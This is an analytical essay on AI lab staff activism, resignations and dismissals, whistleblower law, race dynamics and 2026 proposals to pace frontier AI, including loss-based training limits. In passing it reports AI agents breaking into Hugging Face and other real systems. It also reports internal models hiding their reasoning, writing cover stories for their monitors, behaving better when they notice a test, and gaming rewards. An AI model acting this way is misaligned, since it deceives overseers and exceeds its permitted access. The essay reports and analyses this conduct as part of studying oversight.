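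The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox a few days after Leike and Sutskever left. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel people's equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not take their equity and that they were free to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the threat had kept most people quiet.

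This is the clearest case of employees changing a lab's behavior. OpenAI had used the threat for years and dropped it within days of its exposure, so it is hard to think of another cause. Conceding was also easy because OpenAI did not have to delay a model or give up computing power, while defending the agreements would have made job candidates wonder what former employees weren't allowed to say.

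Anthropic also faced some pressure, and that summer its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company. He said Anthropic was removing them.

Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, credited the company for the change. But in a post quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, he added that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed something. Former employees could now say they thought OpenAI was reckless, but they still couldn't publish the confidential information that might prove it.

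### A right to warn

Hilton and Kokotajlo were among the 13 people who tried to close that gap on 4 June 2024 with an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. About half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

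The signatories' argument, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports it, was that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. They thought employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account while governments were not doing so. They asked the labs for four things:

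- no agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- a culture of open criticism
- no retaliation against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

A lab would find the last of these the hardest to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other processes had failed. A frontier lab's secrets also include methods that a careless rival could copy. The signatories accepted that trade secrets needed protection, but they did not say who would settle disputes over whether a document was mainly a trade secret or a warning.

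Platformer's Casey Newton complained that the group called the company reckless without offering many details. This is partly unfair, since the signatories' point was that giving details could get them sued. But the lack of detail is also why the letter had less effect than Piper's Vox articles. The letter's readers had to take the signatories' word for their claims, without documents like the exit agreements that Piper's readers could judge for themselves.

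OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns. That year, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind accepted the fourth request.

The signatories had a recent reason to worry about retaliation. That April, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, discusses the account Aschenbrenner gave in June. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document about safety with three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that a major reason for his firing was a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns.

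### The departures of February 2026

Several researchers left in one week in February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes them as people whose job was to build safety guardrails inside the labs. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on 9 February with a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that people had told the chatbot their most private fears, and that a company dependent on advertising would be tempted to exploit them.

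OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team that week, which it had set up in 2024 to help employees and the public understand its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The six or seven members moved to other work, and their leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist. The team's closure mattered less than the end of Superalignment because its job was mostly communication, but OpenAI had now disbanded two teams with "alignment" in their names in under two years.

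Neither company announced a change in response to the resignations. Sharma had not asked for a change that Anthropic could make. Hitzig's complaint was specific, but addressing it would have required OpenAI to give up or restructure a new source of income. OpenAI continued with the advertisements.

### Pacing the Frontier

The next campaign, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from people who were staying at the labs. It appeared on 28 July 2026, less than two weeks after the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that the world might need to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow the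 whole frontier together.

A group of 1,134 AI staff asked only that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Stan's count of 1,134 signatures was from 28 July. It had reached 1,171 the next day, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, put it at more than 1,300 on 9 September. The list was unusually senior:

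| Company | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann; Jan Leike |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, vice-president for AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Summer Yue, director of alignment and risk |
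| Thinking Machines | John Schulman, chief scientist |

Some of them went further in their personal comments. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI research that improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival required coordination to slow the race.

OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the statement, so it is weak evidence that employees can change what their employers do. Their endorsement wasn't a concession, since the statement asked Washington, not the labs, to act. Staff may have persuaded executives beforehand, or executives may have welcomed a statement that made governments responsible. The statement probably helped most by showing people at rival companies how many others shared their worries. An engineer who had kept quiet for fear of seeming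 eccentric could now cite the chief scientist's support for it.

The labs kept building models in the meantime. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training that summer, partly because of growing concern and partly to investigate how their models had got into real computer systems. The break-ins alone would probably have been enough reason to pause. On 28 August, a month after Pachocki and Chen signed, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best model it had released. This was consistent with the statement, which asked only for the ability to slow down later.

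### Coxon leaves, Hubinger and Marks stay

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in the second week of September, he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

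The Anthropic whistleblower left two months before any of his equity would vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). By then his post had more than 115 million views.

Labs have often answered such warnings by suggesting that the person leaving is an outlier. Anthropic could not credibly say this of Coxon, because two of his senior colleagues shared his concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger had defended Anthropic's safety policy in 2023 as a pause done right. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight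 team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them.

Both men kept their jobs, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that Anthropic had not officially responded to the resignation. The company deserves some credit for employing people who can say this in public. It was also preparing to sell shares, and SiliconANGLE quotes the investor Azeem Azhar as saying that Anthropic would have to list the risk in its filing if it were intellectually honest.

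The race that Coxon objected to continued, but the attention he drew may have had smaller effects. Benton, who was moving to METR, published an explanation of leaving Anthropic earlier than planned, and a month later Bengio urged others to quit. On 12 September, within a week of Coxon's post, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic made a similar commitment that month. But both labs had been working with METR before Coxon resigned, and the escapes of AI agents that summer had given them other reasons to invite inspectors. His post may have sped up the promises, but it probably didn't cause them.

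### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang had helped run OpenAI's programme for formally arguing that a model is safe. She had also coined the term "pacing", and 394 OpenAI employees had signed the statement that made it popular.

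OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. After they published a letter on 8 October, the company added that a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but it did not say what any of the three had shared or with whom.

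Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts they published with it. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him, but not in writing, that he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak replied. The investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was working out the rules as it went along.

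Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Advanced models usually write out their thinking before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of rule-breaking. A new design that does more of its reasoning internally would remove this check. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with directors and top executives, and removed sensitive details from what he shared. All three denied giving *The Information* its September story about such a design in Astra. They pointed out that the leak had damaged their negotiations with other companies.

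OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle who is right. The three have given a detailed account, and OpenAI disputes it without saying publicly which details are wrong. That somewhat favours the three, but employers have legal and privacy reasons not to publish evidence against people they have fired. Their letter also shows how OpenAI could believe it had a case. If the rules were still changing during the investigation, Korbak could have acted in good faith and still shared something his managers thought he shouldn't have.

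The effect on their colleagues is the same whoever is right. Safety researchers at OpenAI now know that three people lost their jobs after work that involved outside contacts or sensitive material, but they don't know exactly what those people did that wasn't allowed. The sensible response is to tell outsiders less. That would be a problem for embedded evaluators, who learn a lot from employees willing to explain what isn't in the documents.

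Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could meet the last request with a few pages of rules, and it has its own reason to do so, because clear rules would make any future dismissal easier to defend.

### Robinson and the anonymous two dozen

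David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at almost the same time. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. He also told Simon that OpenAI's culture was broken (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

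Robinson mainly objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, watching for problems and improving the safeguards. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he said this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Learning from failures is acceptable when a chatbot gives a rude answer, but not when the failure is a break-in at another company. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. No reporter has linked his resignation to the three dismissals.

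Other employees stayed and talked to reporters anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, those models had been hard or impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to keep such models inside the companies, others wanted to stop training new ones, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the danger was.

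Two dozen sources are a lot for one article, but the companies have thousands of employees, and the most worried people are the most likely to call a reporter. Still, Hubinger and Marks had said much the same under their own names. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security.

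Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back the general release of new advanced models. Staff pressure may well have contributed, but six days is very little time for an article to change such a decision. The article's sources may already have been winning the argument when they described it.

### Which levers worked?

| Case | Lever | What people wanted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
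| Altman's firing, 2023 | Formal authority | A chief executive the board could trust | Altman returned within five days |
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Threat to leave together | Altman back, directors out | Staff got Altman back and three directors left |
| Superalignment, 2024 | Resignation | More effort and computing for safety | OpenAI closed the team and created a safety committee |
| Exit agreements, 2024 | Publicity | Freedom to criticise | OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week |
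| "Right to Warn", 2024 | Collective statement | Protection for disclosing risks | OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Collective statement | Government tools for slowing AI | Two labs endorsed the request |
| Coxon, 2026 | Resignation and publicity | An end to the race | Senior colleagues agreed in public |

Of these means of influence, only formal authority could legally compel a lab to act, and it lasted less than a week. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same problem. If its directors ever acted against Amodei, they would need much of the staff to accept their reasons, and would have to be ready to explain them on the first day.

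The threat to leave together was much stronger, but employees have used it only to bring back a chief executive. It was credible in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could have continued the same work under the same boss at a richer company. People who want every lab to slow down have no such option. Moving to a rival would just shift the work, and leaving the industry would mean giving up a great deal of money. If the 394 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had all threatened to leave unless the company met some condition, it would have had to take them seriously. They made no such threat, and the petition had OpenAI's approval.

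A single resignation does a lab little direct harm, because the lab can usually hire a replacement. Its influence comes from the attention it gets, which depends on whether people believe the person leaving. Coxon was more credible because he had given up his unvested equity, and he became more so after Hubinger and Marks backed him. They could do this only because they still worked at Anthropic, which is an argument against all the worried employees leaving at once.

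Publicity got the quickest result when it used documents to expose a specific practice that OpenAI could easily stop. Complaints about a lab's culture or pace are at least as important, but a company can always reply that it is improving, and outsiders have trouble checking whether that is true.

### What whistleblower law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer is breaking the law. The "Right to Warn" signatories objected that this left out many of the dangers they worried about, because those dangers were not yet regulated. For example, a lab could legally train a model that its own staff thought might escape human control.

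California's SB 53, which also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report activity they reasonably believe poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the activity is legal. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, and tell them each month what the company is doing about their reports.

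If a dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This rule helps employees a good deal, because employers can nearly always find another reason for firing someone.

But the protection depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 covers reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover posts on X, essays in *The Atlantic* or calls to Axios, and it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR. Coxon might not have qualified even if he had stayed and gone to the attorney general, because his job was training models rather than managing their risks. Korbak's job was much closer to the kind the law covers, but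 his discussions with METR would not have counted as protected reports unless some other law covered them.

European law gives more protection to people who go public. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act on their report, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But the directive applies to breaches of EU law, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in California.

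## Does a safety-minded lab slow the race or speed it up?

Coxon said that Anthropic's staff race because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Even if they are right about their rivals, racing could still be a mistake. Whether it is depends on how much safer Anthropic is than the other labs and how much its presence speeds them up, and nobody has measured either.

Invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if an ordinary lab is leading when AI becomes dangerously powerful, and 10% if a careful lab is. With only ordinary labs in the race, the risk is 20%. If a careful lab enters and has a 40% chance of leading, the risk falls to 16%:

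0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%

But the other labs now have one more competitor, and labs in a hurry cut corners. If this haste multiplies the risk by m, the risk becomes 16% × m, which is back at 20% when m = 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25. An ordinary lab's risk has then risen from 20% to 25%, and the careful lab's from 10% to 12.5%. Two people who agree that the careful lab is twice as safe can still disagree about whether it should exist if one thinks m is 1.05 and the other thinks it is 1.5.

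The break-even value of m moves a lot if the other numbers change:

| Assumption | Risk after entry, before haste | m that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 16% | 1.25 |
| Rivals copy the careful lab's safeguards, so their risk falls to 15% | 13% | 1.54 |
| Competition makes the careful lab less careful, so its risk rises to 15% | 18% | 1.11 |
| Alignment is very hard: 95% for ordinary labs, 90% for the careful one | 93% | 1.02 |

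Amodei's Race to the Top is a bet that rivals will copy the careful lab. Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the last row, where almost any haste outweighs the benefit. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point without the arithmetic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks Anthropic looks great if its methods can solve the problems, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond those methods.

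The model also assumes that only the leading lab can cause a catastrophe. If any lab near the front could, a new one adds danger however careful it is. The model also leaves out the effect on the labs that the careful people left. If OpenAI became less careful when Amodei and his colleagues left, that offset part of Anthropic's benefit to safety. The most important omission may be agreements between labs, which a new competitor could make easier or harder to reach.

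### Did rivals copy Anthropic's safety policy?

The best-known evidence that labs copy one another is the spread of frontier safety policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

But governments were asking for the same thing. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and its own guidance recommended deciding in advance which capabilities would require which safeguards. DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit. The labs also shared a source, METR, which had recommended such policies to the whole industry.

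OpenAI might therefore have written a policy around that time without Anthropic's example. Anthropic probably led rivals to adopt policies sooner and influenced what those policies contained, because it is easier to ask a company for the kind of document a competitor has already written. Governments could also cite Anthropic's policy as proof that their requests were reasonable, so some of its influence on rivals may have come through governments.

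Rivals can also copy a lab that weakens its commitments. OpenAI added its exception for cases where competitors are careless about six months after Anthropic widened its own. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he hoped other companies would make similar changes, which he thought would reduce risk. If they do, Anthropic's critics and supporters could both cite those changes as proof of its influence.

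Amodei's evidence from recruiting is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that candidates may praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which gives rivals a false impression of what recruits care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good. His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages other labs to do both.

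### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic once held back a model to avoid starting a race. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude in March 2023, after the public had seen from ChatGPT what such a model could do.

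If Anthropic had released Claude that summer, the rush that followed ChatGPT might have begun a few months earlier, so the delay probably helped a little. It also let OpenAI become the company most people associate with chatbots. But *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic and told their staff to launch one within weeks. If that is right, Anthropic hurried OpenAI without releasing anything. OpenAI had other reasons to launch, and this was only one decision, but the episode is unusually direct evidence that m is greater than 1.

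One contributor to the forum discussion *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* thought Anthropic shortened timelines "at least a little", though not that much. They argued that even a lab unconcerned about extinction has reasons to delay a release, such as fixing bugs and improving security, but that another serious competitor makes it more willing to skip that work.

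Anthropic's restraint did not last. Dustin Moskovitz got the impression from a conversation with Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch, though the company never publicly made a firm promise. In 2023 it told investors that the leading companies could soon get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Defenders suggested that "anyone" might mean new entrants, and that Anthropic could still plan to stay level with OpenAI or slightly behind. When Claude 3 came out in March 2024, they could also say that on most tests it did little better than GPT-4, which was by then a year old.

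The defence that Anthropic stays behind its rivals to avoid speeding them up no longer works. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic's December 2026 figures, in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on an index that combines many benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. An unreleased Claude model from November scored 186.3. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the small gap between the released models may mean nothing, but Anthropic is clearly not trailing.

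In an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting in 2026. Having joined in October 2024, Zarkesh did not see the earliest debates, but the public record broadly fits this account.

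### Did human feedback speed up the race?

People were arguing about whether safety researchers speed up the labs before Anthropic existed. The main example in that argument is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one of the 2017 experiments by Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons between short video clips, which a person made in less than an hour. The person could recognise a good backflip even though the researchers could not easily have written a formula for one.

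Critics argue that safety researchers' work on training models with human feedback indirectly paid for more capable models. In early 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model trained with this method to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger at 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, which also relied on the method, came out that November and brought enormous investment into the whole industry.

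Christiano defended the work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed to get simple methods working before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise an AI on tasks that people can't judge well. He also thought that holding the method back would at best have created an overhang. People would have gone on underestimating their models' abilities for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt when somebody found a way to bring out those abilities.

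OpenAI's experiments give him some further support. A version of GPT-3 that learned only by imitating answers written by people, not from comparisons, was also much more popular than the original. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, so they would probably have sold useful chatbots without this method, though somewhat worse ones or somewhat later.

The overhang argument is less convincing as a complete defence. A delay of a year or two would have given alignment researchers more time before the investment boom, even if progress had been faster afterwards. However, ChatGPT alarmed people who had ignored the danger, including Bengio, and without it politicians might have started paying attention later too. The work probably did bring the commercial boom forward, but it is much harder to say whether that made a catastrophe more likely. Christiano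 and Amodei did the work at OpenAI, so it is poor evidence about the effect of founding a separate lab.

### Two proposals for slowing down

If the labs agreed to slow down together, an extra competitor would do much less harm. By September 2026, leaders of two of the most advanced labs publicly favoured slowing down. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He published this three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

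The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Besides embedded evaluators, he wanted democratic governments to work with the industry to govern the pace. He also wanted the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls.

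In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. The law would require companies to accept embedded evaluators, follow his speed limits on recursive self-improvement, assess risks, and submit to testing and audits. It would also regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed its next training run by at least six weeks.

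In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the essay but thought it relied too much on what America could do alone. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, Lifland would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

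Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But his figures support part of Lifland's case. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Unless export controls lengthen that lead, America could not slow down alone for long without losing it.

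#### OpenAI's common limits

Pachocki (2026) made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He wanted labs to set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developers train it to do anything else. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, rising to 4 if the probability were always one quarter.

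Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that they would help competitors see where the company stood. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change is an artefact of the measurement.

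*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. If loss kept falling at the 2026 rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. Pachocki proposed that labs commit not to cross a limit until they had achieved a specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI. One such advance would be a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, a method he expects to become less reliable.

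The limits would need a common way of measuring loss. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits the same text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. A lab that splits the sentence into 12 tokens reports a loss of 1 per token, while a lab that splits it into 16 reports 0.75. The second model would look more advanced and closer to the limit. Labs could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could prepare that text fairly easily.

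#### Kaplan's three objections

On 4 December Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was eager to work together on shared measures. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but had three drawbacks when used as a limit.

His most convincing objection is that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's models show this clearly:

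| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, the scores of three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140.5 while their loss stayed at 0.279.

Kaplan also argues that labs could make their loss look worse without making their products worse. They might, for example, change how they finish pretraining or train the model partly on something other than predicting the next token. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so a lab would give up almost nothing by doing this. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model trained never to use the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity. They think auditors would catch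 anything that obvious, but that honest people could disagree about whether subtler changes counted as cheating.

He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. Among four recent Claude models that went into this later training together, the larger ones behaved better in automated alignment tests. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misalignment, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67.

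Kaplan admits that this evidence is preliminary, 机器之心 reports. Fable 5.2 was the model that most often seemed to notice it was being tested, and it may have behaved better only for that reason. A stronger pretrained model may also do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which is the danger Pachocki most wants to avoid. Kaplan replies that the models doing the monitoring would improve too, but nobody has shown that they would improve enough.

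Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries labs could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues share this worry, because a lab that later broke the limit could use all those discoveries at once, and anyone who stole them could use them sooner. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal, because time gained now is valuable and labs could add other limits later, but they want an outside body to judge whether labs comply, and Pachocki's post doesn't name one.

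The two labs disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and had acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both prefer these kinds of measurements to relying on computing power. Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so they fall below the threshold in California's and New York's AI laws.

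Kaplan's preferred measure doesn't obviously favour Anthropic. Anthropic's unreleased model has the highest known score on the company's own capability index, so a limit on that score could stop Anthropic before anyone else. But he hasn't proposed a specific limit, and until someone chooses a number, Anthropic can't lose anything by supporting a limit.

### Can labs that distrust each other agree?

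Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's reason for competing makes it harder for the company to agree to any limit. If you believe Anthropic will do more good than its rivals, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and almost any decision that might put it behind seems irresponsible. The company also has a reason to think badly of its rivals, because the more it trusts OpenAI, the harder it is to justify racing against them.

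Zarkesh says this applies to individual employees too. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and Zarkesh didn't recognise the extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving. Zarkesh blames Anthropic for pushing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and helping Chinese labs, which can train their own models on Claude's answers. But Zarkesh is more worried that Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish views" of its competitors and China have made cooperation harder.

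Using the same invented numbers, suppose the labs have a 50% chance of agreeing to slow down, and an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe to 5%. Without the careful lab, the overall risk is 12.5%. With it, the risk falls to 10.5%, provided the lab doesn't speed up the race. But if the careful lab's distrust reduces the chance of an agreement from 50% to 30%, the risk is 12.7%, slightly higher than without the lab. If the lab instead raises the chance to 60%, the risk falls to 9.4%.

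Zarkesh considers OpenAI's disclosure a "true olive branch", because labs guard these figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026) reports that Amodei's second essay gave the disclosure one sentence of praise in more than 4,000 words. Zarkesh found this dismissive. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员* (2026), relaying Business Insider's coverage, adds that Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to talk more, and thinks it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hope to influence.

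Kaplan's reply, three days after Zarkesh last updated the letter, is some evidence against this. He published the data that Zarkesh had said labs almost never share, and he took OpenAI's proposal seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, had also called on Anthropic to publish its figures, so outside pressure may have helped. This is a fairly clear case of one lab persuading another by example, but it was OpenAI that persuaded Anthropic. Pachocki had linked to Amodei's September essay when he explained why shared safety measures were urgent, so Amodei can fairly claim some credit. Still, the exchange shows that a lab can set an example without Anthropic's founding story.

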